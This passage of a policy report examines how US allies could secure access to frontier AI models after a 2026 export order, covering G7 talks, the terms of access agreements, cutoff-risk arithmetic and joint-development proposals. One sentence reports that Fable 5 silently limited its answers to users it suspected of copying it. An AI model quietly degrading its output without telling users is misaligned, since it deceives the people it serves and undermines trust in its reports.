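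The government had more leverage in the dispute because a close substitute was available. With only one frontier supplier, the department would have had to accept the exceptions, do without the model or try to force the company to comply. People who want elected officials to have the last word should therefore want several suppliers, while people who hope companies will refuse some government uses have a reason to prefer few, or at least suppliers that refuse together. Anthropic has had some leverage since then too, as in June and July, when the same administration negotiated with it for earlier access to its new models.

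The dispute also supports the allies' argument. The Pentagon found it unacceptable that a supplier might refuse a use the buyer considered lawful. An allied defense ministry that buys Claude or GPT faces the same risk, and the US government can also stop the service even when the supplier wants to provide it.

### Facts, values and trust

Some of these disagreements would end if both sides had better data. Others would continue even if everyone agreed on every number.

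| Disagreement | Kind | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How soon attackers get abilities like Astra's | Fact | Running new open models on the same test networks |
| Whether allied sites are easier to rob than American ones | Fact | Inspections and breach records, mostly secret |
| Whether cutoffs push customers toward China | Fact | Usage by country over a year or more |
| Whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons | Partly fact | Realistic tests, plus a decision on how many errors are acceptable |
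| How much an allied hospital's safety counts against an American one's | Value | Political choice |
| Whether a company may refuse a lawful military use | Value | Legislation or contracts |
| Whether Washington will keep a promise of access in a crisis | Trust | A record of keeping such promises |

The most useful fact to settle is whether open models are only half a year behind the frontier. If they were three years behind, a careful government could fix many weaknesses before attackers caught up, and strict limits on weights would be easy to defend. If the gap is half a year or less, a government that refuses to share has little time to show that refusing helps, and most of the benefit goes to whoever can use the model immediately. The evidence supports fast access for vetted allied security teams more strongly than it supports handing over weights, because access helps defenders before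 attackers catch up, while handing over weights adds a risk that nobody can undo.

Better data would do less to resolve the disagreement over trust. An American official may believe that an allied data center is safe today and still worry about who will run it after that country's next election. The ally has the same worry about Washington, and both the withdrawal of the Diffusion Framework and the June order give it reason to worry.

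## Schemes for guaranteed allied access

Allied governments began asking Washington for guaranteed access within days of the June export order, but no public agreement had given it to them by December. Several schemes cover parts of what they want. Some would share models, while others concern the supply of minerals and chips or time on American government computers.

### What the G7 leaders discussed and what they signed

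Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned that it showed the danger of relying too much on American providers (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The G7 summit opened the next day in Evian, France, and at the opening dinner delegates raised the matter with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had signed the letter to Anthropic.

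G7 leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreign users. The partners could be countries or companies, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). The account comes from three unnamed diplomats, and no draft became public. The ban then covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so an exemption would have restored ordinary hosted use of Fable as well as access to Mythos, a restricted model. After Fable returned on July 1, only access to Mythos remained to be negotiated.

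At a lunch on June 17, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules for AI. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Amodei wanted members to have "structured access" to frontier models, trade chips and components among themselves, excluding China, and cooperate against AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum to set testing standards.

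Structured access most likely means access to restricted models, while Altman's forum is closer to early access for safety testers. OpenAI's Chris Lehane connected the two, telling reporters that common standards could be a "pathway" to continued access, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). The companies had a commercial interest in these proposals, since Anthropic had lost every foreign customer for its two best models five days earlier. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports that Canada supported the idea and that the lunch produced no binding commitments.

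The leaders' written commitments were modest. In the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), one of nine statements from the summit, they asked finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks, and asked a group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". They also called on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but in a paragraph about energy and other commodities. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) adds that the leaders agreed to share data and develop common standards for assessing AI models, so an ally could learn more about a model without getting to use it.

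### What followed

Bitter also reports that French President Macron expected progress on access within weeks. Commerce's June 26 letter did create trusted partners for Mythos, but they were American institutions. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Four days later Commerce lifted the controls altogether, so allies no longer needed an exemption.

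The Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose restrictions on access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Anthropic resumed its plan to offer Mythos to 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. The EU, still waiting for Mythos, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and sent a delegation to Washington to arrange regular talks on technology. NATO leaders met in Ankara in July, but the dispute over access "stays in the corridors", according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

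By September, the United States had a program called "trusted partner" that gives companies advanced models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after and the program as poorly understood outside the administration. The part of the Evian idea that covered companies has survived in some form, but no country-wide exemption has appeared. Although Britain has the best access of any ally, the White House turned against early testing by the British AI Security Institute in September, then relented in October.

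### Exports, supply chains and supercomputers

The US government also promotes AI sales to allies. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete packages from groups of American companies, combining chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. An ally that buys a package gets ordinary hosted use or, if the equipment is in its own data centers, a model running on its soil. But the packages must comply with US export controls, so a letter like the one in June could still block use of the model.

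The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) argues that companies left to themselves will sell to the most lucrative buyers, who may not be the most strategically important. It recommends that the government focus on treaty allies and undecided countries in the Global South, and help finance projects where capital is scarce. This would make American AI easier to buy but would do little for buyers worried about losing access to it.

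Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a partnership to secure the minerals, chips and energy that AI requires. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, said in a speech at the Hudson Institute that American-led systems should become "the global default". The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity at the partnership's June summit. The partnership itself had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan by August, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, which also notes criticism that it is non-binding and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

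In mid-November some of the partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which treats the security of AI supply chains as a shared responsibility. The signatories agreed to identify sensitive technology, protect it better and set up working groups on supply problems. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports ten signatories. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports nine and says Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow.

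None of these commitments appears to include the use of a model. In late June, European governments were joining Pax Silica while the White House was still restricting their access to frontier AI. These governments offered to help secure the inputs to American models without getting guaranteed access to the models in return. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, told Axios that governments intended to work with American AI where they could and "build around what we can't".

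*Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* (Sofi, 2026) proposes sharing computing power instead. It would open the Genesis Mission, a US program that links the Department of Energy's supercomputers for AI research, to Australia and Britain, the United States' partners in the AUKUS security partnership. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, all American. The order that created the program only mentions exploring international collaboration "to the extent appropriate".

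Under Sofi's plan, Australia could train a model on its own submarines' sonar recordings and keep control of the result. Officials would approve agreed defense projects in advance, review other research case by case and notify Congress of large requests. One practical obstacle is that the United States and Australia don't recognize each other's security clearances, so agencies would have to vet each researcher twice. The plan also includes the termination clauses usual in defense agreements, so Australia could keep its finished model but lose the machines it needs to train the next one.

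| Scheme | What an ally would get | Rung of sharing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 trusted partners | An exemption from US limits on foreign users | Access to restricted models | No public agreement between countries |
| Amodei and Hassabis's coalition | Structured access, and chip trade without China | Mostly access to restricted models | Proposal |
| US export program | Chips, cloud services and models in one package | Hosted use or models on allied soil | US policy, with no guarantee against export controls |
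| Pax Silica | Cooperation on minerals, chips and energy | None | Signed but non-binding |
| AUKUS computing | Time on US government supercomputers | Close to joint development | Proposal |

### The terms of an access agreement

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that allies need to know what determines the capability they receive, when Washington can restrict it and what protects them from a sudden cutoff. A usable agreement would have to cover at least seven points. The table gives an illustrative weak and strong version of each, because no government has published a draft.

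| Term | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Companies that US officials approve one by one | Any organization that an allied government certifies under joint rules |
| Which models, and when | A list of named models | Whatever comparable American customers can use, in the same version, within 30 days |
| Security duties | "Appropriate" safeguards | Named standards, inspections and incident reports within 72 hours |
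| Dealings with China | Alignment with US policy | No use of the shared models by Chinese organizations |
| Withdrawal | At any time | 90 days' notice, or an emergency suspension that expires after 14 days unless renewed |
| Disputes | Talks between officials | A joint panel that can award compensation |
| What the ally gives | Payment for the service | Payment, testing staff, threat reports and secure supplies of chip equipment |

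Certifying organizations rather than individuals would avoid the nationality checks that shut down Fable. For example, the agreement should clear a German hospital and its staff, including any doctors from Syria or India, and make the hospital responsible for who logs in.

A list of named models would soon be out of date, and access to the right model doesn't guarantee access to its full abilities. Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, recalls that Anthropic apologized on June 11 because Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected of copying its technology. A supplier could weaken a hosted model for a whole country just as quietly. *Chicago Policy Review* contrasts this with the export of fighter aircraft, whose abilities are largely fixed at delivery. An ally could check for such limits by sending the same test questions through an American account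 and one of its own.

The date matters most for restricted models, where a 30-day delay would cost the ally's defenders about a sixth of their half-year head start.

Limits on dealings with China could be the most burdensome term for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on technology cooperation with China in its AI partnership with the United States. A ban on giving Chinese organizations access to the shared models would have little effect on most allies, but a ban on running Chinese open-weight models would take away their cheapest fallback and make them more dependent on the supplier they worry about.

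Dispute settlement is the hardest term to enforce. The United States has long held that each country judges its own security needs, and it rejected the World Trade Organization panel rulings against its steel and aluminum tariffs in 2022. It would probably also reject a panel's order to restore access to a model. Compensation is more realistic, particularly if both governments pay a deposit in advance, so that the panel can release money without further consent from either.

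*Chicago Policy Review* calls for mutual obligations, with allies reporting incidents, controlling who uses the models and limiting onward transfer in return for better access. A European Commission spokesperson told reporters in July that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", which would rule out trading away parts of the EU's AI Act for access.

### When a promise is worth relying on

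A promise is credible if the government that made it will still have good reason to keep it in a crisis. An ally can't know this in advance, but it can work out how confident it needs to be.

Suppose losing American models would cost a country $40 billion, and a fallback that prevents the whole loss costs $4 billion. If p is the chance of a cutoff, relying on the supplier has an expected cost of p × $40 billion. It is cheaper than the fallback only if

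p × 40 < 4, or p < 0.10

The country should rely on the promise only if it estimates the chance of a cutoff at less than 10 percent. In general, this threshold is the cost of the fallback divided by the loss the fallback would prevent.

That 10 percent covers the fallback's whole lifetime. If $4 billion buys five years of protection, the chance of a cutoff has to stay below about 2.1 percent a year to keep the total under 10 percent (1 − (1 − 0.021)⁵ ≈ 0.10). The June order doesn't show that the risk is higher than this. It removed two models for less than three weeks while close substitutes remained available, and it did far less than $40 billion of damage to any one country. But after June, a finance minister would have trouble defending an estimate as low as 2.1 percent a year, or about one major cutoff every 48 years.

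Advance notice reduces the harm from a cutoff but not its likelihood. If 90 days' warning halves the loss to $20 billion, the country can go without a fallback until the chance of a cutoff reaches 20 percent, rather than 10 percent. A ban on Chinese open models would also raise this threshold to 20 percent if it doubled the fallback's cost to $8 billion, but it would leave the country worse off. At a 15 percent chance of a cutoff, the country would previously have bought the fallback for $4 billion, but it would now go without one and face an expected loss of $6 billion.

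An agreement can make a cutoff less likely only by giving Washington less reason to impose one or more to lose by doing so. The June order followed a report about weak safeguards in a model that anyone could use, so stricter security in allied hospitals would not have prevented it. A register of approved users might have shortened the cutoff, as one did for Mythos. A rule limiting each suspension to the flawed function would also have helped, if the supplier could isolate that function.

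Compensation raises the cost of a cutoff, though even several billion dollars might not matter to a president who feared a major cyberattack. An act of Congress would bind later officials more firmly than an executive promise, but a later Congress could repeal it.

The ally could also threaten to withhold something Washington needs. The Netherlands could in principle stop the Dutch company ASML from servicing its machines, but that would also hurt ASML and chipmakers in other allied countries. *Chicago Policy Review* adds that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the harder Washington will try to replace it at home.

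A fallback can make a cutoff less likely. If Washington wanted to use access to win a trade dispute, a country that could manage without American models would be a poor target. The simple calculation leaves this out, so it somewhat undervalues the fallback. The benefit disappears if Washington is acting because it fears a model is dangerous, since the ally's ability to cope would not affect that decision.

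### What happened with earlier technologies

Britain once relied on an American promise of this kind. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war. Few members of Congress knew about the agreement, and in 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended most of the sharing. Britain decided to build its own bomb in 1947, tested one in 1952 and had a working hydrogen bomb by late 1957. In 1958 Congress changed the law, and the two countries signed a defense agreement that still governs their nuclear cooperation.

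The episode supports putting an access promise into law. It also suggests that an ally is in a better bargaining position when it has something of its own to offer, because the 1958 amendment reserved the closest cooperation for allies that had already made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also helped Britain win that cooperation.

The comparison with AI is weak because Britain had to reach a fixed standard, while AI models keep improving. A bomb that worked in 1952 still worked in 1958, but an ally that needed 12 years to match the models of 2026 would have little to trade. The 1958 agreement also gave Britain knowledge that the United States could not take back, whereas access to a hosted model can be withdrawn.

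The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and even after that could still deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, before any cutoff and despite American assurances, and Russia and China also developed their own. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and conclude that such assurances are never fully credible, even between allies.

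Europe could take its time with Galileo, which began its first services in 2016, because what people needed from a navigation satellite had changed little since 2000. A national frontier model would need a successor within months, and the spending would continue. GPS also had no paying customers to lose, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI earn money abroad and have a strong reason to argue against a cutoff, although that did not prevent one in June.

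In the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. The controls failed because programmers could copy the methods from published research and free software, and Washington had largely dropped the controls by 2000. Open-weight models can spread in the same way, but hosted models can't, so controls on hosted models would probably last longer.

The encryption export rules better illustrate the risk of selling allies a weaker version. American companies made browsers with deliberately short keys for foreign users, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one of these keys in about eight days with ordinary workstations. Web software still supported the weak keys long after the rules ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force some modern connections to use them, including connections to American websites. A weakened model wouldn't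 leave this kind of flaw in other software, but an allied hospital with a poorer tool for finding security holes could still spread malware to its American partners.

Allies had more say in COCOM, the committee through which Western governments coordinated limits on sales to the Soviet bloc from around 1950 to 1994. Members agreed on common lists of what to restrict and enforced them under their own laws. COCOM is a useful model for deciding jointly what to keep from China, but it never guaranteed that members could buy from one another.

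In 1982, President Reagan extended American sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline to European companies that used American technology. Britain and France told their companies to deliver anyway, and Washington lifted the sanctions within five months. The Europeans could refuse because their factories already had the equipment and designs. In June 2026, by contrast, no allied government could order Fable to keep running, because Anthropic had the weights.

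### Objections and replies

American officials could object that no president should promise a foreign country a model that doesn't exist yet and may turn out to be dangerous. An agreement can largely avoid this objection by promising allies the same treatment as American users. If a model were judged too dangerous for American hospitals, French hospitals would have no claim to it either. The agreement would still conflict with any plan to give American defenders a few months' head start. Officials would then have to show that delaying allied access prevented more leaks than it caused attacks on allies.

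Another complaint is that allies want the benefits of an industry they failed to build. Trump told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was "losing their way entrepreneurially". *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (Rose, 2026) reports that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz partly agreed at Evian, saying that Europe had to catch up on technology. But allied customers pay for the models, which helps fund the next ones. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued at Evian that access was in both sides' interest because "our financial systems are interconnected" (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026).

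A guarantee would also reduce Washington's leverage. Ferren replies that allies won't adopt American AI if the government keeps restricting it without warning, and Washington has leverage only while allies depend on American AI. The evidence that customers left after June is weak, so an official could reasonably think Washington has more room to use its leverage than Ferren suggests.

China objects to a closed group. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the Pax Silica signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is politicizing the supply chain. On the day of the Evian lunch, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for an AI cooperation organization open to all countries, according to Quartz (2026). Countries outside the American group can already use Chinese open weights,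 but membership in Wang's organization would not by itself oblige Chinese developers to release their next models.

Countries friendly to Washington have a stronger complaint about being excluded when nobody explains why. Canada is in the G7 and supported the coalition at Evian, but it is not in Pax Silica, and Bean lists its absence among the criticisms. Published entry rules would let an excluded country see what it has to change, or show that it was left out for political reasons.

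Critics of tiered access worry about its effects inside alliances. *Chicago Policy Review* expects tiers to shape trust as well as reflect it. The 2025 country tiers had already split the EU. If a new scheme gave Germany better access than Poland, a limit on onward transfer could stop a hospital group with wards in Munich and Warsaw from using the same software in both cities. Ranking organizations by their security would be fairer and probably safer, since a careless German bank is a bigger risk than a careful Polish one, but it would take many more inspectors.

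European governments have raised a different concern about the American-led groups. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that, before the San Francisco meeting, EU countries complained of vague definitions and risks to their freedom to regulate. Lehane's suggestion that standards could lead to access gives them some reason to worry about that freedom. A regulator may hesitate to fine an American developer if its country's hospitals could lose their place in the queue for access as a result. Supporters can reply that common tests would spare developers repeating the same work in every country. An agreement could keep that benefit and still protect regulators by stating that a model can never be withdrawn because a country enforced a law that applies equally to all companies.

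## Proposals for building frontier AI jointly

An ally that part-owns a frontier model and holds a copy of it depends less on promises from the United States. Two detailed plans describe how a group of countries could jointly build such a model. In the first, the United States leads and its allies join, while in the second, countries pool their resources without the United States or China.

### A partnership led by the United States

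Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the US government, its allies and Western companies jointly pay for the largest training runs. The allies include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU countries, and the companies include Nvidia, ASML, TSMC, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper dates from September 2024 and went online in July 2025.

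Belfield's model for joint development is the F-35 fighter program. Lockheed Martin leads it, several allies share the cost, and a country that pays more gets more technology, more subcontracts and earlier aircraft. Belfield gives the program's initial research cost as $400 billion, similar to the cost of a data center for a 2030 training run. That figure is closer to the cost of developing and buying the whole American fleet. Belfield acknowledges that the program is notorious for delays and overspending.

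The partnership would grow in five phases:

1. The governments agree on money, sites and private partners. They order the next generation of AI chips in advance, because companies will already have bought the current one.
2. The partnership builds a data center and trains one frontier model, testing it before, during and after training.
3. If that works, the partners pay for a larger data center and a new model every one to two years. Each step is a separate decision, so nobody commits the full cost at the start.
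4. The remaining private and national frontier projects join.
5. The partnership offers rivals such as China information and perhaps inspections, but not membership.

In the fourth phase, chipmakers would sell their newest chips first to the partnership, and eventually perhaps only to it, for a set period. After training a model, the partnership would pass the chips on to licensed organizations in member countries. This phase doesn't ban private frontier training, and companies outside the partnership could build smaller models or adapt the partnership's. Belfield describes the change as "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

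Google would be the hardest company to bring in this way, because the partnership would have to claim chips that Google designs itself, and those chips make up about a fifth of the world's AI compute. Taiwan's membership would make that easier, since nearly all advanced AI chips pass through its factories.

Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions and consult the allies, who could always withdraw. The data centers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Allies could use the model through hosted access, or licensed organizations in each country could receive the weights under monitoring, much as power stations receive enriched uranium. Local weights would protect a German hospital far better than hosted access would against another order like the one in June.

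Belfield also ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are judgments, and feasibility matters most because the project has to start before it can deliver the other advantages. The cost argument for a joint project has also weakened. In 2024 Belfield thought that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a data center would be risking its survival. The big cloud companies are investing nearly $700 billion this year without a government partner.

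### A partnership without the two leaders

Allies have some leverage because they could build a model without the United States. They have Dutch lithography machines, Asian chip factories, and British and Canadian researchers. Belfield considers such a project a distant second choice, mainly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) make joint development their first choice in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. Oxford's AI governance initiative published the plan, whose 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They argue that a country becomes dependent if it adopts American or Chinese AI, but falls behind if it doesn't. They propose a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial AI resources but too few to reach the frontier alone.

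Countries that train a model jointly can split the fixed cost of training. If ten countries split the cost of a $5 billion model equally, each would pay $500 million instead of the $5 billion it would spend to train its own. Each country could then pay to run the model for its own users.

The members would first pool computing power. The blueprint relies on public supercomputers such as Germany's Jupiter, with 24,000 AI chips, and on planned EU "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. That date now looks optimistic, because the EU only opened bidding for the sites on July 30, 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed and that the chips would be American. Washington could therefore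 still block a partnership that excluded the United States.

Researchers are the second shared resource. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this count includes a Canadian who has worked in California for 20 years, so it is weak evidence of how many would move. Members would also share the high cost of producing expert-labeled data, which companies usually keep private.

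Abecassis and colleagues don't expect the partnership to match American spending. They want it to bet on new methods, particularly for reasoning and reliability, and cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to the frontier for less money. But both followed approaches that others had already found, which is easier than finding new ones.

The partnership would have a few core sites, and its managers would not need every member's consent for each decision. Countries could contribute money, chips, data or staff and might receive rights in proportion. The plan leaves the founders to decide whether to license the models, host them centrally or publish the weights. This may be the most important choice for a small member, because if a central operator in France held the only copy of a model, a Polish hospital would depend on France instead of the United States.

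The blueprint also argues that members shouldn't simply download open-weight models, because some licenses restrict military use and governments will probably stop the release of weights once models become dangerous enough. A year later, no government has done so, even with a model as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro, though Beijing could still stop the next release.

### CERN and Intelsat as models

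People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's members pay roughly according to national income, and each has one vote on its council. They built ever larger particle accelerators that no single European country could easily afford. In 2024, the European Commission was reportedly considering a CERN-inspired plan to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years.

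CERN publishes its results, and political rivals have worked there together. Belfield thinks the comparison fails here, because a frontier model has military uses and a spy could copy it. A laboratory as open as CERN would in effect be publishing its weights.

The satellite organization Intelsat was more commercial, and Washington had more control over it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964 to run a worldwide communications network. Washington started with 60.1 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent. Important decisions also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, 8.5 points were enough after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5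 points, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, and its network reached every continent by 1969. The United States had promised to renegotiate the agreement later in return for a quick deal on favorable terms. The new agreement took effect in 1973, capped the US share of the votes at 40 percent and took management away from an American company. An AI agreement could likewise give the United States control at first and set a fixed date for sharing more of it. But Intelsat began before satellite communications had powerful private owners, while a joint AI project would need the support of companies that already earn more than $100 billion a year.

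Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a design based on this history. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more AI companies to do the work.

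The United States would own 52 percent, the other eight founders would together own 15 percent, and countries that agreed not to train frontier models would own 10 percent. The project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages. Companies could buy shares, but only countries could vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders.

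The first of those two requirements may not constrain the United States. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and their shares didn't count, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 percent, enough to meet the requirement alone. The second requirement would still protect the allies, because six of the nine founders would have to agree and four allies could therefore block the United States.

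The plan also guards against an American takeover by splitting the encrypted weights among the founders and giving their leaders switches that can shut down the data centers. Splitting the weights protects stored copies better than a running model, because chips need usable weights to answer questions. If each founder could use the switches alone, any of nine governments could interrupt a hospital's access to the model.

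| | Allied partnership | Oxford blueprint | CERN-style laboratory | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and allied democracies | Countries other than the United States and China | Mostly European countries | Nine founders, and others that buy in |
| Money | Governments and companies, eventually hundreds of billions of dollars | Pooled contributions, with tens of billions for infrastructure | Payments based on national income | Shares that members buy |
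| Who holds the weights | The partnership, and perhaps licensed organizations in each country | Founders decide | Anyone, if it publishes like CERN | Each founder holds an encrypted part |
| Who votes | Washington decides and consults allies | Members oversee appointed managers, with no set voting rule | One vote per country | By share, with an extra check for major decisions |
| Security | American agencies guard sites in the United States | Members avoid foreign-owned computing where they can | Weak, if it is as open as CERN | Very strict, with shutdown switches |
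| Private firms | Partners first, then part of the project | Build products on the shared models | Suppliers and users | Contractors, with no frontier training of their own |

### What governments have funded

No government has funded the allied partnership or Intelsat for AGI. The coalition that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis proposed at the G7 summit is also still only an idea, and it was mostly about access.

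The nearest thing to a funded joint laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a nonprofit research lab that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched on December 2, 2026. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts the starting budget at more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged €800 million of it over five years. They include the American chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, which belongs to the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets.

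The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year, or about 11,400 chips running nonstop. The EU still has to approve the legal body that will run the lab. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

EFAI aims to pursue research beyond today's language models that takes too long for venture capital and needs too much computing for universities. It shares the blueprint's interest in new methods and CERN's commitment to open science, but its budget is much smaller than either plan would need to work at the frontier.

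Two other projects are narrower still. Current AI, a nonprofit whose backers include France, Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce, has $400 million committed to free public AI, according to Stanciuc's *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (2026). CERN itself is working with the French developer Mistral on models for physics, according to Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026).

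### Reach the frontier, follow it or specialize

Anthropic spends around $20 billion a year on computing for research, according to the rough estimate used earlier. To match one leading company, a joint project would need a similar sum in its first year and more each year after that.

EFAI's €1 billion would cover Anthropic's total computing bill for about ten days. If its 11,400 chips are about as fast as Nvidia's H100, they provide less than 1 percent of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the withdrawn Diffusion Framework, would occupy all of them for about eight months. EFAI has the resources to test unusual ideas, but not to compete with Claude or GPT by training the same kind of model.

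The Oxford blueprint gives no total budget. It projects that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of chips and other hardware for the leading computing cluster will rise from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion. These projections already look low. A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front, though that includes the building. The blueprint also notes that its figures cover single runs and clusters, while a leading developer may pay for several a year.

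Staying a year behind the frontier is much cheaper than keeping up with it. On the trends described earlier, matching a model a year later costs about a quarter as much. If research got cheaper at the same rate, a partnership might be able to stay one year behind for $5 billion a year. But anyone can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is only about three months behind. The partnership would control its own model, but that model would be weaker than Kimi, so the spending makes sense mainly as insurance against China ending its free releases.

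| Project | Money | Most likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Allied partnership | Eventually hundreds of billions of dollars | Reaches the frontier if the leading companies join |
| Intelsat for AGI | Enough for training runs 3 to 10 times larger than otherwise | Reaches the frontier, since it hires the leaders |
| CERN-inspired EU plan | €100 billion over five to seven years | Follows closely, and might reach the frontier |
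| Oxford blueprint | No fixed total | Follows, unless a new method pays off |
| EFAI | More than €1 billion to start, plus chip time | Specializes in long-term research |
| Current AI | $400 million | Specializes in public tools |

### From four developers to one

The Oxford blueprint and EFAI would each add a developer. The allied partnership and Intelsat for AGI would eventually put nearly all Western frontier training in one project, which would give control to more governments but reduce the number of developers.

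The concentration index measures both changes. A market with four equal developers scores 2,500, and a market with one scores 10,000. If all four developers are American, the score by country is 10,000, and the voting shares proposed in *Intelsat for AGI* would lower it to roughly 3,000. That drop overstates what allies would gain, because the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to win every ordinary decision.

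Belfield defends the merger partly on grounds of legitimacy. A few companies already make choices that affect everyone, and a group of elected governments has a better claim to make them. Members would also have to discuss evidence with one another, which might stop one leader from taking a reckless risk. These benefits are greater for countries inside the project than for those outside. A hospital in Brazil can choose among several American suppliers today, but after the merger it would have only one, and Brazil's government would have little influence over that supplier.

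Security is a better argument for merging, though tighter security would have drawbacks. Belfield wrote that in 2024 no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, and that only the fourth and fifth protect against determined states. A government-backed project could vet staff intrusively and make them work in windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and drive people away. They would be especially hard on companies with many foreign-born engineers.

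Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) agrees that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, although it might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. The paper finds no reason in principle why the US government couldn't secure several companies instead.

A merger would also reduce racing between Western companies and might give them a longer lead over China. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together used about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, 2.6 times as many as OpenAI alone. Since frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, combining their chips would equal about seven months of growth (ln 2.6 / ln 5 ≈ 0.6 years). The project could spend those months on safety tests without falling behind.

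Merging developers would give a joint project a one-time gain, which slow committee decisions could erase. A project no further ahead than today's leaders would lose its lead over open-weight models if approvals added three months to each release. China might respond by merging its own developers or blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had promoted the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to justify a pause in development. Competition has some safety benefits, since companies look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals. Governments could use regulation to limit the worst racing while keeping several developers.

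If a serious flaw took the one frontier model offline, as happened to Fable in June, the hospital would be left with only older, smaller or Chinese models.

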